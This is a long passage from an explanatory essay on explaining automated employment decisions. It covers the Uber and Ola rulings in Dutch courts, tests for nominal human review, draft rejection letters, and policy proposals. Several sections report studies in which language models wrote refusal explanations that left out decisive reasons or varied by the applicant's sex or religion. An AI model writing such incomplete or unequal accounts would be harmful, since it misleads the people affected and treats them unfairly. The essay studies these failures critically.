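Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola asked the Dutch courts to decide whether the companies' reviewers had done enough. In the best-known case, Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon for alleged fraud, which the drivers denied. According to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*, their union said Uber had never shown them the evidence or let them appeal.

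Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its software looked for signs of fraud, and a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this argument in March 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore didn't apply.

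Ola did worse on the same day, when the court found that an algorithm's deductions from one driver's earnings amounted to an automated decision, according to Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers worked on the drivers' side. Ola had to explain the logic behind the decision, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) call this the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that a month later, in a short ruling in a separate case, the court treated other Uber dismissals as solely automated and ordered the company to reinstate the drivers within a week.

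The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding about human intervention on 4 April 2023. Uber again said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a temporarily blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

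Uber described its process in much the same way to both courts. The District Court ruled on that description, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the process worked as described. An employer that relies on human review should therefore record, for each case, who reviewed it, which documents they opened, whether they contacted the worker and what they concluded. Requiring two people to agree adds little protection if both look at the same flag. In the absence case, phoning the colleague would have helped more than adding a second reviewer.

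### What the companies had to disclose

Because the Court of Appeal treated the Uber dismissals as automated, the company owed the drivers an explanation. In the linked judgments, the court required information on the factors behind a decision and their weights "at an aggregate level". According to Metikoš, this information had to be complete enough for the drivers to understand the reasons for the decision. The dismissed drivers were also entitled to the personal data behind the deactivations, so that they could check its accuracy. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not sufficiently shown this.

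The judgments also covered everyday decisions, such as how Uber matches drivers with passengers and calculates fares. Ola had to disclose the performance tags it kept on drivers and how it used their earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" to allocate work, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. The companies had two months to comply and risked daily penalties of several thousand euros if they didn't.

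Both companies had argued that the information was a trade secret and that dishonest drivers could use it to evade the fraud checks. The second objection is more serious, because a driver who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. Dutch law allows a company to refuse access when refusing is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court held that withholding everything was neither, because the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. A fraud team can tell a driver that it counted unusually long detours against him without saying how many kilometres trigger a flag.

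The drivers didn't win on every point of law. The court limited the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) to solely automated decisions, relying partly on the English and French versions of the text. Metikoš finds this argument unconvincing because both versions also allow a broader reading. He points out that Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

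The narrow reading gives companies an incentive to introduce real review, which is desirable. But a worker who gets a real review may lose the right to an explanation of the system, even if its recommendation changed the outcome.

On 5 October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the court order in the cases of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, without a cap. The drivers' union ADCU says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the company had supplied only more information about the human review and nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic. Uber also tried to argue again that the decisions weren't automated. The judge thought it possible that Uber was deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model.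 Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* notes that the court did accept Uber's explanation to a third driver.

Uber had in effect answered a question about its software by describing its staff. Nadia's employer would do the same if it answered her request by naming the manager who approved the recommendation.

### The 2026 fine

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. It announced the fine in August 2026, after an investigation that began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, reports that the fine covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's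 decisions to block these accounts.

That finding goes further than the Court of Appeal's, which was that Uber hadn't shown its review to be more than symbolic. It also concerns different deactivations, since the drivers in the court case had permanently lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber told Reuters suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber said it would appeal, so the finding may be overturned.

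IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the authority also found Uber hadn't adequately told drivers that the decisions were automated. Drivers who don't know a decision was automated have no reason to ask for a human review.

Some decisions can hardly be reviewed individually. The foundation WIE International has brought a class action against Uber over the software that assigns rides and sets drivers' pay for each one. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the writ, alleges that no person takes part in these decisions. It cites a preliminary estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch data set earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are right, adding a reviewer would not be practical, because nobody can examine every fare before the ride starts. A person could only review the pricing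 rules, or a driver's results over several months.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

Vendors often add explanations to their products so that reviewers can judge the recommendations. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested whether this works with 410 HR managers in Germany. They rebuilt part of the dashboard of a real recruiting tool, which ranks applicants and shows how well their skills match the job. In the original dashboard, the top applicant gets an A despite a much lower skill match than those ranked just below, with no explanation on the screen.

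Every manager first saw the dashboard without explanations. The researchers then randomly assigned each manager to one of three versions that included an explanation. The first listed the features that had mattered for the result, the second gave counterfactuals under the heading "What if?", and the third set out the general criteria behind the ranking.

The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each dashboard seemed, and whether they could act on it. They also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five factual statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". The number of correct answers measured their objective understanding. To measure AI literacy, the managers rated their own ability to do things like explain how machine learning works or name weaknesses of AI.

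All three explanations made the dashboard more appealing. The average rating rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with the list of features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 with the ranking criteria. The increases were statistically significant only among managers with medium or high AI literacy.

The results for understanding were different. This table shows the managers' average number of correct answers out of five, before and after they saw an explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

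| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The ranking criteria made every group less accurate, even though managers as a whole rated that version more highly. Random guessing among the three answers would get 1.67 right on average, so most groups weren't far above chance with or without an explanation.

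The one large improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35, probably overstates the benefit. That group started well below the other two groups with high AI literacy, although all three had seen the same dashboard, and Kalff and Simbeck suspect the group was unusual. If it had started at 2.4, about where the others did, it would have gained roughly 1 answer instead of 1.4. With nine comparisons, some of the smaller declines could be due to chance. They could also reflect fatigue, since everyone saw the version with an explanation second and no group saw the plain dashboard twice.

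Managers who rated their AI literacy highly did worse on the plain dashboard than those who rated it low, which suggests overconfidence. An employer could choose reviewers by giving candidates a few dashboards with known errors and seeing who notices the errors, but it shouldn't rely on who feels comfortable with AI.

The study measured how well managers read a dashboard, not whom they would hire. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington, studied hiring decisions in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose among applicants for 16 occupations using recommendations from a simulated AI system. When the system showed no racial preference, or when there was no system, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When it favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even though they thought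 the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

An older experiment suggests that explanations don't break this habit, even though they could give people grounds to disagree. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people work on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, helped by a system about as accurate as they were. People with the system's help did better than either people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, the fraud reviewers who tried eight versions of Shapley values became more confident but no more accurate.

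These experiments used models and tasks that differ from a promotion system that reads personnel files, and better explanations may yet help. For now, the results are a good reason to withhold both the recommendation and its explanation until the reviewer has reached a decision. The reviewer can then use the explanation as a list of things to check.

### Signs that a review is nominal

An appeals panel can't watch the reviewer at work, but it can ask for records. Several patterns in those records suggest that nobody is really reviewing the decisions, though each also has an innocent explanation.

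| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never overrule the system | They may be approving whatever they receive | That they missed anything, unless someone knows how often the system is wrong |
| They spend seconds on each case | They can't have read a long file | That they read carefully when they take longer |
| They never open the underlying records | They relied on the system's summary | That opening a record changed anyone's mind |
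| They never contact workers | They decided without hearing the other side | That a conversation was necessary in every case |
| Their written reasons repeat the system's | They may have copied them | That they disagreed with the reasons or never considered them |

The overrule rate is the figure an employer is most likely to have, but it doesn't show by itself whether the reviewer catches mistakes. Suppose the absence program raises 1,000 flags in a year and the reviewer confirms them all. The program may have wrongly counted protected leave in 50 cases that the reviewer missed, or it may have made no mistakes, so that confirming every flag was correct. To find out, somebody has to check a random sample of the flags in full and estimate how many were wrong.

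A high overrule rate is little proof that the reviews are fair. A reviewer could overrule the system to help friends, or because of prejudices that aren't built into the system. The company should compare overruled and confirmed cases by employees' sex, age and use of leave, as it would with the system's own decisions.

The time a reviewer spends on a case is more informative when it is very short. At 240 words a minute, a personnel file of 4,000 words takes about 17 minutes to read, so a reviewer who decided Nadia's case in 40 seconds didn't read it. For an absence flag, 40 seconds may be plenty if the leave records are on the same screen. A long time doesn't show that the reviewer read the file, because they may have left it open while at lunch.

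A company can learn more by testing its reviewers directly. It could add 20 made-up files to their queue, each with an approved leave that the program counted as absence, and see how many of these errors they catch. Whatever a reviewer's overrule rate, catching 18 would show that they are looking at the records, and catching only two would show that they aren't.

Files like Nadia's allow a further test, because the model recommends her in 48% of runs and rejects her in the rest. The company could take 100 equally close files from past rounds, for which the system has produced both verdicts. It would show reviewers a "Yes" on a random half and a "No" on the others. Suppose they approve 44 of the 50 applicants with a "Yes" and 9 of the 50 with a "No":

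88% − 18% = 70 percentage points

The margin of error is about 14 points. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so the system's verdict must have caused most of the difference. These verdicts also contain almost no information about the applicants, since another run could have produced the opposite verdict. A reviewer who judged independently would approve about the same share of each half.

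Such a result would support an argument that the company "draws strongly" on the system, the phrase the EU's highest court used in the SCHUFA case, even if each reviewer believed they had made up their own mind. A small difference would be weaker evidence for the company, because reviewers who suspect a test may take more care than usual.

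## Writing the explanation for the worker

After the tests and the review, somebody at the company has to write to Nadia. The easiest way is to paste the model's own reasons into a standard letter:

> Dear Nadia,
>
> Thank you for applying to become a team leader. We have decided not to promote you. You have limited experience of leading projects and no experience of managing a budget. We encourage you to gain experience in both and to apply again.

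This is polite and specific, and probably better than most rejections. A longer letter could contain only what the company can support:

> Dear Nadia,
>
> We have decided not to promote you to team leader. An AI system recommended against it, and your manager, Eva Lang, followed the recommendation.
>
> 1. The system read your CV, your last three appraisals, one reference and the employment dates in our personnel database. The database shows a 14-month gap between March 2023 and June 2024.
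> 2. The system's answer varies. When we later ran it 200 times on the same file, it recommended you 96 times.
> 3. The gap probably lowered your chances. When we removed it from the file, the system recommended you 120 times out of 200. We cannot tell whether the gap decided the run we relied on.
> 4. The system's explanation said that you lack budget experience. Adding that experience to your file made no clear difference. The explanation also mentioned how few projects you have led. We have not tested whether that affected the recommendation.
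> 5. Eva Lang agreed with the recommendation because your file lists only two projects. She did not assess the rest of your file.
> 6. If any of these records is wrong, you can write to the personnel office. It will correct the record and we will decide again. You do not have to tell us the reason for the gap.
> 7. You can appeal within 14 days. A panel member who has not seen the recommendation will read your whole file, and the panel can reverse the decision. We will not fill the post before then.

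### Line by line

The short letter says the company gave the decision "careful consideration", but Lang checked only one item in the file. The longer letter discloses this, which strengthens Nadia's argument that the decision was in effect automated and that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation. If the company doesn't want to disclose that, it can have someone review the whole file before it writes to her, and describe that review instead.

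The remark about projects is accurate, since her file lists only two, and it explains why Lang agreed. Nobody knows whether it also explains what the system did. The longer letter therefore gives it as Lang's reason and says the company hasn't tested how the number of projects affects the system.

The remark about budgets is also true of her file, but nothing in the tests suggests that it mattered. The company could have left budgets out of the longer letter. But Nadia can probably get the system's written assessment by requesting her personal data, and if she finds the sentence about budgets there with no explanation, she may assume that budgets mattered.

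"We encourage you to develop in these areas" implies that doing so would help, and the company has no evidence that it would. The longer letter is less kind because it gives no advice, but the company doesn't know what would be enough.

Only the longer letter mentions the gap, and the sentences about it need the most careful wording. They include "probably" because the margin of error was almost as large as the measured effect. The letter leaves out the size of that margin, the model version and the instructions. According to *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025), the person affected needs simple explanations in lay terms, while an auditor needs logs, counterfactuals and reproducible justifications. The company can keep the technical material in an annex for the appeals panel and give it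 to Nadia if she asks.

The short letter omits the lines about records, corrections and appeals. With those lines, Nadia could spot an error in her record and would know who can fix it.

### What the true account costs the employer

The longer letter tells Nadia that a career gap counted against her. Under EU law, a criterion that looks neutral can be indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A penalty for career gaps could disadvantage women in this way. *Pramana* (2026), citing research by Fuller and colleagues, says applicant-tracking software screens out qualified American workers, including caregivers returning after employment gaps.

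The letter doesn't prove discrimination. Nadia would still have to show that the penalty disadvantages women, and the company could argue that a team leader needs recent experience. But when a language model applied the penalty, it's harder for the company to argue that exactly this penalty was necessary, because nobody there chose the criterion or decided how much it should count.

If the system marks Nadia down for a gap, it may have marked down other applicants with gaps, and each of them could also use the admission in her letter.

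A lawyer who read both letters might well advise the company to send neither. Schütt and Löser, writing for the German legal publisher Haufe, tell employers to limit their liability by keeping rejections short and neutral and giving no specific reasons. They apply this to internal applicants too, although they recognise that employers often want to send a colleague something more personal. In their view, even saying that another applicant "suits us better" can count as an indication of discrimination. They suggest writing that the company chose the best-qualified applicant.

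A German ruling gives employers a reason for this caution. Mondaq's *German court orders company to pay €2500* describes a company that rejected a man in a letter that referred to nimble female hands. The company said it had meant only that the work required small, dexterous hands, but the Nuremberg Labour Court found direct sex discrimination. A vaguer letter would have hidden the discrimination and saved the company €2,500.

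The rules of evidence also give employers a reason to be vague. According to *How do I prove that a rejection was discriminatory?*, guidance from Germany's federal anti-discrimination agency (Antidiskriminierungsstelle), an applicant must present circumstantial evidence of discrimination before the employer has to prove anything. An overly general rejection of someone with a protected characteristic is not enough, but false, changing or contradictory reasons can be.

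The short letter is riskier than it looks because the company's own tests contradict the reason about budgets. If Nadia asks again and the company reruns the model, it may also end up giving her a second, different reason. A vague letter avoids both problems, as does the true one, but the true one discloses the gap.

A vague explanation can be legally risky. MTH Partner's *Labour law* reports that in 2012 the EU's highest court found no right under EU law to learn why an application was rejected, but held that refusing information could in some circumstances suggest discrimination. The applicant in that case still lost. Where the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, a sentence about the best-qualified applicant won't satisfy it. Vagueness can also hurt the business. *Zara* (2025), a paper about software that writes interview feedback, notes that employers who give rejected applicants little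 or no feedback lose people who might have reapplied or recommended them. Nadia still works at the company, so she could also become a worse colleague or leave.

An employer that never runs the tests is better protected, because it can truthfully say that it knows of no effect from career gaps. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this incentive in a study of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates. In late 2023, 155 students searched for these documents at 391 employers, and the researchers could verify 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and 23 of the 26 that answered a survey said it didn't apply. But the maximum penalty was $547,500 a year, and a discrimination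 case can cost much more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that lawyers may consider non-compliance "less risky than providing evidence for such litigation".

That calculation may be changing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns that a recent audit shows the city's enforcement agency how to find companies that don't comply.

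Once Nadia's employer has the test results, its main problem is the decision itself, which rewording the letter can't fix. If the employer can't justify counting the gap, it should have someone decide again, ignoring the gap, before it writes to her. The letter can then report the new decision and give grounds that a named person is prepared to defend.

### Whether the advice would work

A true reason can be useless to someone who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. The model Gemma-4-12B explains only that the assets are too high, so a family that brings them under the limit and reapplies is refused again.

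Suppose Nadia's company used two fixed rules, one excluding anyone with a gap of more than 12 months and one excluding anyone who has led fewer than three projects. She fails both. A letter that mentions only projects is accurate, but leading a third wouldn't get her the job. In general, write *R* for a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself, and *C* for the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out what the person is asking for. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision only if:

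C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every such R

The explanation has to cite at least one fact from each independent reason. Here the reasons are {gap} and {projects}, so a letter that cites only the projects leaves out the first reason. If the two reasons shared a fact, citing that fact would be enough.

Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, four for access to computer resources and three for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each model saw the request, the refusal and the rules, and wrote two to four sentences explaining the refusal. A program checked whether any change to the facts cited in the explanation could reverse the refusal. On 210 refusals with several reasons, explanations from the 11 small open models failed this check 30% to 77% of the time, and those from the four larger open models failed 3% to 56% of the time. Failure rates for the five commercial models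 ranged from about 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to 8% for GPT-6 Luna.

Failures became more common as the number of independent reasons grew. The table gives average failure rates:

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every reason | Four open models with reasoning on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 41% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Three | 67% | 29% | 8% | 2% |
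| Four or more | 88% | 57% | 24% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because an explanation passes if at least one change to the facts it cites would work, even if it never suggests that change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the person, their advice worked as written in only 8% to 56% of explanations. The rates also depend on a language model to identify which facts each explanation cited, though one person's labels led to the same verdict for 95% of a sample of 200.

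None of the rule systems concerned hiring, and the models could read the rules. Someone who asks a chatbot to write up another system's decision may not be able to supply that system's rules. Without the rules, the failure rate of Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, rose from 3% to 42%.

Someone proofreading a notice should ask whether changing exactly the cited facts would reverse the decision, rather than whether the stated reasons are true. Arunkumar asked other language models to rate the explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly, and their ratings barely distinguished explanations that worked from those that didn't. When asked whether changing exactly the cited facts would reverse the decision, GPT-6 Luna rated a working explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time. The writer should also name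 every reason that would be enough for a refusal, and test any advice by editing the file as the advice suggests.

Nadia's real system has no fixed rules, so an edit can raise her chances but can't guarantee the outcome. If nothing she could change would raise her chances, the letter should tell her so.

### Whether everyone gets an equally good explanation

Even a sound letter may be unfair if other applicants get better ones. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences using 80 scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a demographic attribute, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and five models only had to explain it: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. This produced 400 pairs of explanations.

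Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone, hedging and reading level. For example, the two explanations in a pair differed by an average of 30 words. But this average doesn't take into account which group got the longer text, and any two texts are likely to differ somewhat. The study had no control pairs with two names from the same group. If two men's names also produced a difference of 30 words, the result would not be evidence of discrimination.

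Differences that show which group got more are more informative, though less striking. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and made more distinct points. Explanations for Muslims made about 1.5 fewer distinct points than those for Christians, but this comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were 2 words shorter than those for white people, a difference that could be due to chance. Four of the 25 comparisons were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The comparisons combine all four fields, so they don't show what happens in hiring specifically, and no human readers judged whether the longer explanations were better.

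In some cases, though, Qwen3 32B wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Telling it and GPT-OSS 120B to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations didn't significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

An employer can avoid much of this by using the same numbered lines for every applicant and not letting a model decide how much each person learns. If a model fills in the lines, the employer should run the same file under different names, including several from the same group, and count the specific reasons and usable next steps in each version. It should also compare the letters it has sent. This might show that Nadia's male colleague received a date for a follow-up meeting and the name of someone who could help him prepare, while she received two sentences about budgets.

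## Judging policy proposals that rely on explanation

Nadia's employer could write the longer letter only because it had run her file 600 times and was willing to report the results. Current law seldom gives a company a clear reason to do either. Unions, legislators and academics have proposed rules that would require more, but such rules can fail in four ways. They can direct the explanation to someone who can't use it, require the wrong content, require something a language model can't supply, or not specify what happens when the employer has no explanation to give.

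### Five proposals

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, published a complete draft law in 2024, which has not been enacted. According to Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI*, the bill covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Workers and jobseekers would get a personalised statement explaining how AI makes such decisions about them, and could have a person review the decision. The word "personalised" suggests that a standard description of the system would not be enough.

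In December 2025 the European Parliament made a similar request in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It recommends that workers have a right to a "meaningful and comprehensible" explanation, oral or written, when a system makes or substantially influences a decision that affects essential aspects of their job, such as tasks, evaluation, hours, pay or discipline. Promotion is not listed, though the list is not exhaustive. Parliament also wants a human to make every decision on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, discipline and changes in pay. Nadia's employer could argue that this requirement doesn't cover its refusal to promote her, because her pay stayed the same.

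The European Parliament adopted this non-binding resolution by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* that members removed a call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right. In the final text, Parliament asks for "a proposal" without saying that it must be binding, but cites the treaty article under which the EU adopts directives on working conditions.

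The most detailed options come from the University of Oxford. One, which Adams-Prassl proposes in *Regulating AI at Work*, is a written explanation of "the facts, circumstances, and reasons leading to the decision", whether a system took the decision or only supported it. Nadia could discuss these with a competent person, contest the decision and have someone review it. If the facts or reasons turned out to be mistaken or unlawful, the employer would have to correct the decision.

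US Senator Bob Casey introduced the No Robot Bosses Act in 2023, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system. They could use a system's output only if they had tested the system for effectiveness and discrimination, a qualified person had independently corroborated the output, and the worker received plain-language documentation of the output and a chance to dispute it.

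The fifth proposal is the EU's Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission had not published its text by early December 2026. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* reports that Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped for adoption early that month, and Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* says the Commission was still preparing to present it.

For now, anyone judging the Quality Jobs Act has to work from the consultation. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management first among five areas for possible action. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push* reports that the ideas centre on transparency in automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring. But according to Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața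 muncii*, the Commission hadn't decided whether to include an explicit right to contest an algorithm's decision. Without that right, Nadia might learn that her career gap counted but have nobody to complain to.

The legal form was also undecided. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* says the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the consultation's non-legislative options, which it says won't bring the changes workers need. The Commission's earlier reply to Parliament was no firmer, and a parliamentary source quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* called it "real doublespeak".

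### What a language model can supply

Nadia's employer can easily list the documents the system read and the 14-month gap in the database, and Nadia can check them. Reasons are harder to give, because the tests support only a statement about probabilities.

A regulator could accept that as a meaningful explanation. But it might also accept the model's own sentence about budgets, which is written, personal, specific and easy to understand. Neither the Oxford option nor Parliament's recommendation requires the employer to show that the factors it names affected the output. A short clause could add this requirement, and it would help Nadia more than any adjective such as "meaningful". The Oxford option comes closest because it requires correction where reasons prove wrong, but someone has to discover the error first.

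Another of Adams-Prassl's options would be impossible to satisfy literally for a language model. Employers would have to notify workers of all the inputs, criteria, variables, correlations and parameters that a system uses, and of its logic, including weightings. This would take three lines for the simple scoring model that gave Nadia 66 points, but for a language model it would mean listing billions of weights. The notice must also be concise, although it has eleven items. A lawmaker who adopted this option would do better to require employers to report the measured effects of changes to a worker's file on the system's output.

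| Proposal | Who receives the account | What it contains | Can a company supply it for a language model? | What follows if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUC bill | The worker; unions also get data | How AI makes decisions about the worker | In part, through tests | In a discrimination case, the reversed burden of proof works against the employer |
| Parliament's resolution | The worker; representatives get general information | A meaningful explanation of the decision | In part, through tests | The worker can ask the employer for a review |
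| Oxford options | The worker; representatives and regulators get more | Facts, circumstances and reasons; weightings in a general notice | Facts yes, reasons in part, weightings no | The employer must correct erroneous or unlawful decisions |
| No Robot Bosses Act | The worker | Documentation of the output | Yes, if a description of the output is enough | The employer may not use the output |
| Quality Jobs Act | No text yet | Greater transparency, in the consultation | Depends on the text | Undecided |

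### When a lender can't give its reasons

American credit law has dealt with the last column for decades. When a lender turns someone down, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, "you didn't reach the required score" is not a sufficient reason. The lender must name factors it actually considered, and it can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant would find it puzzling.

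The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons when a decision rests on a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average are the reasons. Suppose Nadia's employer did this with its simple scoring model, where the pass mark is 70:

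| | Nadia | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 40 | 36 | 43 |
| Appraisals | 40 | 37 | 31 |
| Career gap | −14 | −2 | −6 |
| Total | 66 | 71 | 68 |

Compared with people who just passed, Nadia is behind only on the gap, by 12 points. Compared with all applicants, she is behind by 8 points on the gap and 3 on experience. The gap is her largest shortfall under both methods. The commentary accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar, so a lender can't hide an awkward factor by choosing a convenient reference applicant. This restriction doesn't apply to an employer that explains its scores with Shapley values.

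The resulting notice can still contain very little information, however. A lender may write "length of residence" and needn't add that the applicant's was too short or how long would have been enough. Nadia's notice could consist of just the words "career gap", which would let her dispute the criterion but not plan her next application.

Neither method works for a language model, because no factor has points of its own. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued guidance on complex models in general. It said that a lender could not use an algorithm so complex that the lender couldn't give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model was no defence. The CFPB also warned that lenders who used after-the-fact explanation methods had to check that the approximation was accurate, which might not be possible for some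 models. In September 2023 it added that ticking the nearest box on the sample form wasn't enough. For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases couldn't just write "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both documents in May 2025, as part of a batch of 67. The withdrawal left the act and Regulation B in place, and a borrower can still argue in court that neither contains an exception for complicated models, but now has to do so without the regulator's published view in support. Legislators who want the same rule for employment should write it into the statute.

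Such a rule would affect which model a company chooses as well as what its letter says. A company that must give accurate reasons has a motive to use a model it can explain, which is what Rudin recommends for important decisions. With a language model, the result would vary from case to case. Suppose an applicant lacks a required licence and the system rejects them in 198 of 200 runs. If the company adds the licence to the file and the system then rejects them in only 30 of 200, the missing licence is a specific, accurate and principal reason.

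Nadia's refusal would be harder to justify. Without the gap, the system would still have rejected her in about 40% of runs, so the company can't honestly call the gap the principal reason for refusing her, and it has no better reason to give. Under a strict version of the credit rule, the company couldn't rely on the system's decision and would have to let a person decide. That seems right, since the system's answer was close to a coin toss.

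Lawmakers could go further and bar language models from judging employees. Compliance with a ban would be easier to check than the quality of thousands of explanations. But a ban would also forbid the decision about the licence, where the explanation is sound, and companies could get around it by asking the model for a summary instead of a judgment.

### Independent audits

An audit compares how a system treats different groups of people, without requiring anyone to explain individual decisions. The No Robot Bosses Act calls for testing before use and independent testing at least once a year. Adams-Prassl proposes a yearly impact assessment. Employers would publish it with confidential details removed and give the full version to regulators and worker representatives.

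An annual audit can become outdated if the vendor replaces the model before the next one. Parliament's recommendations would help because they also require consultation on updates that directly affect matters such as pay or evaluation. An audit that swaps men's and women's names on otherwise identical files may also find no bias, even if the system marks down career gaps and most people with gaps are women.

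This makes one part of the TUC's bill risky for Nadia. The bill would make discrimination easier to prove by reversing the burden of proof, but it would also give employers a defence if they met rigorous auditing standards. If the audit never tested for gaps, her employer might defeat a well-founded claim by producing a certificate. The defence should therefore apply only if the audit covered the model and instructions that the company used on her file, and the kind of disadvantage she alleges.

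The defence does have a sensible purpose, because rewarding testing offsets employers' incentive to stay ignorant of what their systems do. The reversed burden of proof also weakens that incentive, because a company that has to disprove discrimination gains little from knowing nothing about its own system.

### A right to a correct decision

Workers often care less about how a system works than about whether it is right about them. Adams-Prassl cites companies that search criminal records for employers and sometimes match an applicant with somebody else's convictions. The applicant needs the employer to discover the mistake and decide again, but doesn't need an explanation of the matching algorithm.

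The Oxford option would work well for Nadia if she had spent the 14 months at a sister company, because the record of a gap would be false and the employer would have to correct any decision based on it. If the gap is real, accuracy is a less useful standard, because no record can settle whether she is ready to lead a team.

But the option also calls for "valid" decision-making processes, which could cover more than accuracy. A process that recommends the same person in 96 runs and rejects her in 104 is hard to call valid, whatever the reasons for each answer. Nadia could make that argument without knowing about gaps, budgets or the inside of the model. She would need the right to have her file run repeatedly and a legal standard for how much variation is acceptable, but the option provides neither.

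Parliament's version is weaker because the worker must ask the employer for a review, and compensation, changes to the system or its withdrawal would follow only if that review found that the decision had infringed the worker's rights. But it is stronger in providing for compensation, since correcting a decision may do little for Nadia once someone else has the post.

### Giving the information to unions

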